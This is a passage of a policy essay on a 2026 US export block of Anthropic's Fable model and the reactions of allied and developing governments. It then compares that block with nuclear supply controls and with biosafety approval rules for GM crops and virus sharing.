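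Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. It also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government gave less detail. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department was responsible for that assessment. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications normally get.

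Anthropic's remedy was to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. So a less exclusive measure worked about as well against the danger the government had identified. The order may have made Anthropic build the filter faster.

A user's nationality was a poor indicator of how dangerous their access was. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a foreign spy can use an American's account.

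### Was using Fable an export?

The government used an obscure instrument, an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* criticises the letter for relying on a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applying it to the whole world. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the government had in mind.

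American law treats some transactions inside the country as exports. If a company in Ohio shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer there, the law counts that as exporting the code to Brazil. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the model's answer, not its parameters or code. BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as receiving it.

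Commerce could argue that people can use a model's answers to copy it, through distillation. The Law Review replies that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government might have had a stronger case if it had kept the 2025 chip rule, which would have created an export category for the parameters of advanced closed models. The Trump administration had withdrawn that rule thirteen months earlier.

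A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. A week later the government lifted the controls, and its legal theory remained uncertain.

### Four readings of the motive

Officials cited both the danger and Anthropic's attitude to it. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Axios (2026) reported that officials had taken Amazon's findings to Anthropic's leaders and felt that the company dismissed them. Officials might reasonably worry more about a developer's safeguards if it dismisses a warning, though rudeness to the government is not a reason to control exports.

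Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Politico, Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which counts against this explanation. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but perhaps only because it had already refused a request.

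In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), Afek Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, thought it plausible that Washington wanted to block Fable for everybody and used export controls because they were the available tool. This fits the law, since the president's order had just ruled out licensing, no statute let the government stop a release, and an export rule that nobody could apply selectively had the same effect as stopping one. If so, foreigners were excluded almost by accident, which would have reassured few foreign governments.

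The Next Web mentions another theory, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to access Mythos.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the order. It took the best product of Anthropic, one of the biggest AI companies, off the market. Amazon, whose researchers supplied the evidence, resells Anthropic's models. A trade association that represents Amazon, Apple and Google wrote an open letter opposing the order. Anthropic's competitors may have gained some customers in those 18 days, but there is no evidence that they asked for the order.

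The settlement is more likely to help incumbents than the block was. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and wants governments to build on it. A shared scale is sensible, since there was no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon finding. But large companies that write a standard are likely to write one they can meet, and the compulsory product standard that Salop and Scheffman describe had a similar origin. Anthropic wants the eventual rules to apply equally to all frontier developers, which would mostly spare startups.

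Regulating by private letter also favors large companies. Anthropic's executives spent much of June in Washington arguing their case and got their model back in less than three weeks. A company with 40 employees might not have got a meeting. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

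### What the allies said and what they paid for

In Ireland on June 14, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Canada had been in the top tier in 2025. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, report that he blamed overreliance on a few American providers. He was therefore criticizing the buyers as much as the seller.

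French and Dutch politicians reacted more strongly. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Shamir also quotes Aura Salla, a Member of the European Parliament, who took the opposite view that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Salla was one of the few European politicians to respond to the danger posed by the models.

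The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). US officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would probably do it for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. When they relaxed it for Fable 5, they did so for everyone.

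France instead discussed releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners". President Emmanuel Macron led talks on this with Amodei and Altman on June 17, while hosting the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies at Evian, Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. EU and American officials discussed a similar scheme. This was awkward for the EU, which had complained in January 2025 about a system that sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them. Its leaders were now asking for such a system, with themselves near the top. The scheme would have been little use to countries unlikely to be on the list, such as Nigeria.

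Requests and speeches are cheap, so it helps to put them next to the money.

| Response | When | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | April 2026 | £500 million |
| Britain's AI Hardware Plan | Early June, before the order | £1.1 billion |
| EU "tech sovereignty" package | Early June, before the order | A plan to expand data centres and chip production |
| Carney's warning | June 14 | Nothing yet |
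| British request for an exemption | Mid-June | Nothing, and Washington refused |
| EU talks on "trusted partners" | June | No American commitment by June 22 |
| Amendment backed by 20 British MPs | June | Would oblige the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy within a year |

The dates in the table come mostly from Chandler (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. All the funding in it came before the block, so the order can't have caused that spending, and the worry about dependence on America was clearly older than Fable. The amounts are also modest. Britain's two programmes total £1.6 billion, roughly 2 percent of the $125 billion that Meta alone planned to invest in 2026. Shamir points out that the EU had been scaling down its plans for giant AI computing centres.

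Government purchasing also leaned the other way. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that 90 percent of the British government's cloud spending goes to the big American providers, including recent deals worth more than £400 million. Boost has a commercial interest in that spending, but it is a fair test of how seriously ministers take their own speeches.

Another option, cheaper than building a national industry, was to use Chinese models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that these would make an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially open models, which a foreign government can't switch off. Leicht added that no country, China included, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution saw more of a downside for Washington, whose declared policy is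 to sell American AI to the world. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argued that the block strengthened other countries' desire for their own AI.

Shamir thought the immediate damage to Europe was small, since OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and most work doesn't need the strongest model. The exception was defence against cyberattacks, where the defenders with the best tools can fix their flaws first. Europe had already waited about two months longer than American organisations for an earlier version of Mythos. The rule was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but for those few weeks it probably left some allied networks a little easier to attack.

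### September at the United Nations

By the time world leaders met in New York in September 2026, the argument had moved on from Fable. Amodei had just called for the leading companies to pace frontier AI development. He and Altman addressed a Security Council session on AI, and Trump dismissed worries about AI as a "hoax". *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, quotes Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, as saying that 128 delegations raised AI that year, up from five in 2022.

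Pakistan gave the most direct answer to Amodei. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took the calls to slow down seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would end up controlling access to the technology. His complaint is close to the one in the subscribers' lawsuit, except that he objected only to a slowdown that would keep everyone else behind the current leaders.

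*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments. Several wanted a part in writing the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI will affect every state and "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted the same for Africa, and Türkiye called for a UN convention, which would be a binding treaty.

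The Democratic Republic of Congo asked for a say and for help. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed fund to build up poorer countries' abilities. She also connected AI to minerals such as cobalt, which her country produces more of than any other. Few other states at the meeting had anything comparable to bargain with. At the Security Council, Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not just be handed standards they had little part in creating.

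India and Nigeria cared more about developing AI without outside interference. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation" to develop its own models according to its own priorities. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But Shettima granted that people could use AI to wage war, and neither government said it would refuse a safety test.

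Argentina came closest to rejecting safety rules outright, and was the only one of the eleven governments to object in principle. President Javier Milei said that government control of AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised not to regulate in advance. He also offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that work with AI agents. His argument is much the same as a16z's argument against SB 1047, and Argentina hopes to attract companies that agree with it.

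### Two invitations

On September 21, just before the speeches, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposed that governments explore an international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the call at launch.

None of those four requests obviously excludes anyone. Testing before release falls on the few companies that build frontier models, so a state without such companies would bear little of the burden and gain some protection. The institution might even give Barbados the voice that Mottley asked for. But the call doesn't bind its supporters, and common standards can shut other states out if only those with testing laboratories write them. Whether Dar's worry is justified depends on who sits on the committee.

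China had a rival offer. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. At the city's annual AI conference a year later, China courted developing countries with training, infrastructure and more influence over global rules, according to Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and wanted countries to have a chance to take part in the AI economy first.

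China has an obvious interest in this, because it trails the United States, faces American controls on chips, and would like other countries to see those controls as an attempt to hold back everyone outside the West. Compared with Mongolia, though, China is an incumbent, and an organisation it founds could give it the same privileged position that it criticises. China's offer is attractive because it starts with access, while the Finnish and Norwegian call starts with control.

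### Would they comply?

These speeches can't show how states would behave under a binding agreement on frontier AI, because none exists. The Trump administration withdrew the 2025 chip rule before companies had to comply with it. The June 2026 order was addressed to a single American company, which obeyed the same day but said the government was wrong. Neither measure imposed any duty on foreign governments.

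The speeches do suggest what such states would object to. Ten of the eleven governments either accepted the idea of international rules or asked only for access and freedom to develop. Their complaints were mostly about who decides and who benefits, and a treaty can address both without weakening any safety test. That is more promising than the dispute over SB 1047, where many opponents didn't want the models regulated at all. Still, a UN speech is a poor predictor of how a government will act. A government loses nothing by supporting rules that would bind only American and Chinese companies, and a demand for a say in the rules can also be an indirect request for delay or money.

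The June block's effect on these views is hard to find. None of the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote mentions Fable or the order, and developing countries were complaining about the digital divide long before there were AI models to withhold. Politicians in Canada, France and the Netherlands complained about the block in June, and Britain asked for an exemption. The 2025 rule had put all four countries in the top tier, so the perception of exclusivity was probably strongest among those that had expected to have access.

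These governments' actions in June are better evidence than their colleagues' statements in September. Britain, France and the EU first asked for their access back, and talked about building their own models while they waited. This suggests they would accept quite demanding safety conditions in exchange for dependable access. Access under Lutnick's letter of June 26 was not dependable, because he could remove any organisation from his list whenever he chose. A state that accepts inspections on those terms takes on a permanent duty in return for access that Washington can withdraw.

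Pakistan and India have faced a version of this bargain before, over nuclear export controls, and both of them built the bomb.

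## Nuclear supply controls and the states they excluded

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it thought unfair to countries without the bomb, so the test broke no treaty on nuclear weapons. The exporting countries then agreed among themselves what they would sell and on what terms, which gave India a second grievance.

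### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), opens with the safety concern that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". It divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

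In return, Article IV recognises these members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the Article IV promise as part of a "system of rewards and benefits" for giving up nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favours incumbents, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. It also enforces its promises unequally. Inspectors can check whether Brazil is diverting uranium, but Article VI, which commits members to negotiate towards disarmament, has no deadline and no inspectors. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so states without the bomb could threaten to let it lapse. They gave up that threat in 1995, when the members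 extended the treaty indefinitely.

It is harder to say what an equal rule would have been. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states would not have accepted a ban on everyone's weapons, and a rule that allowed every state to have them would have defeated the purpose of preventing their spread.

### The London Club

The suppliers began meeting after India's nuclear test and called themselves the "London Club", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, brought them together. French diplomats warned him that controlling sensitive exports to unstable countries was "dangerous ground" and raised "political dangers". France joined after he gave it assurances.

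According to the Wilson Center, American officials were worried about the growing competition to sell reactors. An exporter that insisted on strict inspections could lose the order to one that didn't. Common terms therefore made sense for safety, though a cartel would have wanted them too.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments and is not based on a treaty. Its guidelines, first published in 1978, now cover both specifically nuclear items, such as reactors and fuel, and ordinary industrial goods that could help make a bomb. Each government issues its own export licences, but they agree on the guidelines by consensus. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that a new participant also needs every member's consent and must accept the guidelines in full, so any participating government can keep an applicant out.

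Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country without a recognised right to nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect all its nuclear facilities. The rule cut off most trade with India, Pakistan and Israel, which let inspectors into only some of their facilities, though contracts signed earlier were exempt.

Reactor makers lost customers under this rule, as Nvidia would have under the American chip limits, so it is a poor example of a rule that protects sellers. The controls on enrichment and reprocessing are a better example. Enrichment and reprocessing plants make reactor fuel but can also make material for bombs. Suppliers are very reluctant to sell them, so most countries with nuclear power buy enriched fuel from the few that have these plants. A country can pass every inspection for decades and still be unable to buy the equipment,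 although Article IV recognises its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India carried out five more tests on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan tested two weeks later. That autumn, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) gave the best-known statement of the charge. Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister and wrote in defence of the Indian tests.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council say that nuclear weapons keep them safe. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He also pointed out that many countries without the bomb are protected by one that has it, including NATO's members, Japan and South Korea. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and had since sought a security guarantee without success. Singh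 called these different standards of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

He also complained that the 1995 extension made the privilege of the five permanent, and that China, one of the five, had helped Pakistan's weapons programme without being penalised. The second complaint is more damaging to a safety regime because it concerns a danger the rules were supposed to prevent.

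The phrase "nuclear apartheid" predates Singh's essay. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* used it in February 1998, but to describe the treatment of Pakistan, which was under American sanctions. The phrase spread further after the tests. Palat (1998), *How Asian tests reveal 'nuclear apartheid'?*, used it in a New Zealand newspaper three months before Singh's essay appeared. The Iran Daily has since made a similar charge, that the treaty is "built on discrimination among member states".

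Unfairness probably did not drive India to test. India's government began looking into a nuclear explosion in the mid-1960s, after China's first test and before the treaty existed. In 1998, Himal Southasian argued that the nuclear threat to India had fallen over the previous decade, and mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb. The party that ordered the tests had long promised to build nuclear weapons and had been in office for less than two months. Singh replied that a government seeking votes would have needed only one simple device, but this does not rule out an electoral motive, since a government can want both votes and a working arsenal.

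India's grievance predated its nuclear tests. It had called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and rejected the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The unfairness is therefore probably a better explanation for India's refusal to sign than for its decision to build a bomb.

### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. The United States had campaigned for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and its companies hoped to sell reactors there. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pushed for stricter conditions, and any one of them could have blocked the exemption, but they gave way under American pressure.

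| Country | In the treaty | Has nuclear weapons | May buy reactors under the group's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes, since 2008 |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | No | Yes, though it has never confirmed this | No |

Brazil had forgone nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear trade, and India now had both. Pakistan asked for the same terms as India but didn't get them. China built more reactors in Pakistan anyway, saying that an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 covered them.

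In return for the exemption, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors, and later accepted a version of the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. It also repeated its 1998 promise not to test again. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop making weapons. The suppliers gained inspections at some Indian plants but gave up the principle that the same condition applied to every buyer outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. This made the rule harder to defend, because an exemption now depended on good relations with Washington rather than on a condition any state could meet.

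### A complaint from inside the club

The Non-Aligned Movement, made up of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained for decades about export controls set by groups its members didn't choose. It wants rules that all states negotiate and that apply to all of them equally. China used this language in a 2021 UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. The text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), notes "with concern" that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and says controls should be open to participation by all states. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on these restrictions.

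The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Approving $3.12 Billion Programme Budget, General Assembly Adopts 26 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. Tunisia said afterwards that it had meant to vote yes. Even counting Tunisia, at least 41 of the Non-Aligned Movement's 120 members did not vote for a text written largely in the movement's own words. Some may have disliked the sponsor more than the contents. The United States was among 55 countries that opposed the resolution in the earlier committee vote, Kristin Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Seven weeks before that vote, the United States and Britain had announced they would help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

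China was an odd leader for this campaign because it was one of the treaty's five privileged states and had been in the Nuclear Suppliers Group for 17 years. Since 2016 it has also led the opposition to India's application to join the group. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, also members, co-sponsored the resolution.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) responds to the American defence that export controls affect less than one percent of world trade. It argues that this one percent is the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need in order to catch up. This is a good point, since controls on a small share of trade can still block much of the equipment a country needs to develop. The paper also says that most refused licence applications come from developing countries, but it gives no figures.

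### Why the excluded stayed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn open resentment for half a century, but only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, in 2003. Nearly every state has signed the treaty, according to L'Orient Today, with Israel, India and Pakistan the notable exceptions.

Some treaty members secretly broke the rules. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and Libya and North Korea also cheated. Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty, got around the suppliers' controls. Its engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. These governments had enemies and wanted weapons, so it is hard to see much sign that unfairness influenced what they did.

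Its effect is clearer in smaller refusals. In 1997, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. The protocol is voluntary, and most states have accepted it, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused any extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also has practical reasons to refuse, since it has centrifuge designs to protect and a nuclear-powered submarine to build. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the treaty.

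A much larger group has turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, which has no privileged class and bans the weapons for every member. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are in the process of joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, nor are NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The treaty's first review conference ended on December 4, 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as reported in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The ban has removed no warheads, but its supporters have made this new commitment without leaving the older treaty.

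Most countries had good reasons to stay in the treaty, and these had little to do with fairness. A government that never planned to build a bomb gives up almost nothing by promising not to, and it gets inspections of its neighbours' nuclear plants. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, a 2026 analysis of the treaty's troubles, calls this a "collective-security logic" among the states without weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which once suspected each other, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Others, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American nuclear protection. Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s.

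NTI's *Risky Business* (2026) credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states; there are nine today. It is hard to say how much of that credit the treaty deserves, because alliances and American pressure would have stopped some of the other states anyway. But inspections gave governments a way to prove that they weren't building a bomb, which no alliance provides.

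The treaty's latest failure, in May 2026, also came mostly from other disputes. Its members ended a review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence against an Iranian bomb, while Iran wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a modest agreement on procedure proposed by the conference's president. Campaigners quoted by InDepthNews thought the draft read as if "written by the nuclear-armed States". The members nevertheless restated their general support for the treaty, and Iran was still taking part, though it had more cause than most to walk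 out.

### Does sharing technology buy compliance?

If the bargain works, countries that receive more peaceful nuclear technology should be less likely to seek weapons. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries use nuclear science in medicine, farming and energy. They compared the aid each country received over the years with whether it pursued nuclear weapons, and controlled statistically for other causes of proliferation. They also separated aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, from other aid.

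Countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to have a weapons programme, the opposite of what the bargain implies. The finding doesn't apply to the radiotherapy machines and crop research that make up much of the aid programme.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, had earlier found the same pattern in more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats.

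Neither result proves that the aid caused the programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, so the ambition may have come before the aid. Very few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the statistical results. Politics also affects who gets the aid. Countries at odds with Washington tend to receive more while they sit on the IAEA's governing board, or after they make concessions on nuclear weapons.

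Hymans (2011) had already challenged the idea that civilian nuclear aid brings a developing country closer to a bomb. Using Tito's Yugoslavia as a case study, he argued that such aid can hold back a weapons programme because it gives scientists foreign contacts and careers, and some of the best scientists leave the country.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) studied nuclear power rather than aid and found that countries with energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but they also attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and make the country more vulnerable to sanctions, since its reactors depend on imported fuel and parts. Governments deliberately created much of this restraint because they feared that nuclear power would spread the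 bomb. Miller's finding is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's, because a power station bought from abroad makes a country dependent on its supplier, while skill in handling uranium remains after the supplier leaves.

The IAEA's aid is a weak inducement because countries can often get it without accepting the obligations. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2009 report by the US Congress's auditors, lists aid given between 1997 and 2007 to countries outside the treaty and to others with no full inspection agreement in force. The sums are also small. In a 2018 speech published by the New Paradigms Forum, an American official put his country's voluntary contributions since 2010 at more than $374 million. That is less than half a million dollars a year per country when spread over eight years and more than a hundred countries.

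None of these studies measures how the promise of technology affected treaty membership. Most members were never going to build a bomb, so a statistical test of weapons programmes can't show whether Article IV persuaded them to join or keeps them from leaving.

Iran's experience is a more direct test of the value of access. In 2015 it accepted tight limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

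## Biosafety rules for modified crops and virus samples

Biosafety rules, which governments use to keep engineered organisms and dangerous germs from doing harm, seldom exclude anyone by name, whereas the nuclear suppliers openly excluded India and Pakistan through a condition that both refused to accept. Two sets of biosafety rules still put outsiders at a disadvantage. Meeting the rules for genetically modified (GM) crops cost so much that most universities and small companies gave up, usually without a public protest. Under the system for sharing flu viruses, poor countries were expected to hand over samples with no promise of anything in return, and Indonesia stopped sending them in late 2006.

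### One approval at a time

A GM crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted a gene, often from another species. Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most GM crops survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide, using a gene from the soil bacterium Bt.

Regulators approve GM crops case by case, and each case is an "event", a single successful insertion of a gene at one place in a plant's DNA. If a company inserts the same gene into the same species again and it lands somewhere else, that is a new event and needs a new application. The developer typically has to show what the new protein does, whether it resembles a known poison or allergen, how the harvested crop compares with an ordinary variety, and whether the plant could harm wildlife. Every country that will grow or import the crop can do its own review. Regulators completed more than 4,400 risk assessments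 between 1992 and 2019, according to *Contributions of Genome Editing Technologies Towards Improved Nutrition*.

Breeders can avoid most of this review by getting a similar trait without genetic engineering. For example, seed companies sell crops with a mutation that lets them survive certain weedkillers. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) point out that these crops compete with GM crops without going through the same review.

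The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, extended case-by-case approval to international trade. Before the first shipment of living GM seed, the exporter must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to decide based on a risk assessment. The importing country can make the exporter pay for the assessment, and it can refuse the seed even if the science is uncertain. GM grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure.

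In a reversal of the nuclear case, developing countries and the European Union wanted the controls, and the main exporters resisted them. The United States, Canada and Argentina have never joined the protocol. A country with few biologists had good reason to want advance notice, and the protocol lets each government decide how many tests to demand. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, nevertheless regard it as a very strict restriction on new varieties.

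It is hard to say how much harm the approval rules have prevented. Zilberman and his co-authors report that the vast majority of analyses found GM foods no less safe than traditional ones. That could mean the approval reviews work, or that most of them were unnecessary.

### What approval costs

Companies treat their approval costs as a trade secret, so outsiders have had to estimate them. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, collected more than 70 estimates, ranging from $73,000 to $35 million.

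| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| One event in one country, the lowest estimate | $73,000 |
| First event in a species, in one developing country | $500,000 to $5 million, and two to seven years |
| A disease-resistant potato from two non-profits, including development | $1.3 to $1.5 million, over eight to nine years |
| GM maize in the main growing and importing countries | $6 to $16 million |
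| A major crop grown in two countries and imported by five | $35 million |

The maize figures come from a 2007 study by the economists Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and Julian Alston and the plant scientist Kent Bradford, who examined the files companies submitted to regulators and the companies' own expenses. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* gives the range of those figures, along with the cost of the potato. *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), a summary by ISAAA, a non-profit that supports the technology, attributes 60 percent of the variable costs to four kinds of laboratory work. The largest included growing plant tissue for tests and analysing the tissue's composition. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford left out the cost of delays, which may be larger than the cost of the tests.

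The $35 million figure comes from a survey that the six largest agricultural biotechnology companies commissioned. The companies put the total cost of bringing a GM crop to market at $136 million, so approval accounted for about a quarter. They wanted lighter rules and so had a reason to report high costs, but the gap between $6 million and $35 million also reflects differences in which costs each study included.

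A fixed cost of this kind burdens small firms more than large ones, and the burden is greatest for crops that few farmers plant. A developer that makes $10 per hectare has to sell seed for 50,000 hectares to earn back $500,000, and for 500,000 hectares to earn back $5 million. Assuming the same $10 return, Phillips and Williams count at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company probably couldn't recover even the lowest likely cost within ten years of applying.

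They add that few regulators, if any, have explicitly rejected a GM crop on safety grounds. In many small markets, companies never applied, so a record of applications and refusals would show hardly any exclusion.

### Who was left

Of the 136 GM plants that the US Department of Agriculture released from regulation, 109 belonged to seven major crops, according to *USDA’s revised biotechnology regulation’s contribution to increasing agricultural sustainability*. Eighty of the 136 had no new trait except resistance to weedkillers or insects.

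Universities and public breeders had supplied farmers with new varieties for generations. Graff and his co-authors, who favour the technology, say that public institutions have "virtually ceased using biotechnology" in breeding crops for humanitarian use or public release. Their best-known example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. The improved version was ready in 2005, but the Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024.

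They argue that the technology itself doesn't favour size, because a modified seed works about as well in a garden as on a large farm, and that nearly all the advantage of being big comes from regulation. They probably overstate this. Patents also restrict the use of many basic techniques, and some products failed because nobody would buy them. Monsanto, the American company that led the field, dropped its GM potatoes after McDonald's declined to use them. The two non-profits with the potato show that a public developer can get a crop approved for a few million dollars if it needs approval in only one country. But exported maize needs approval wherever the grain may end up, which usually only a large company can arrange.

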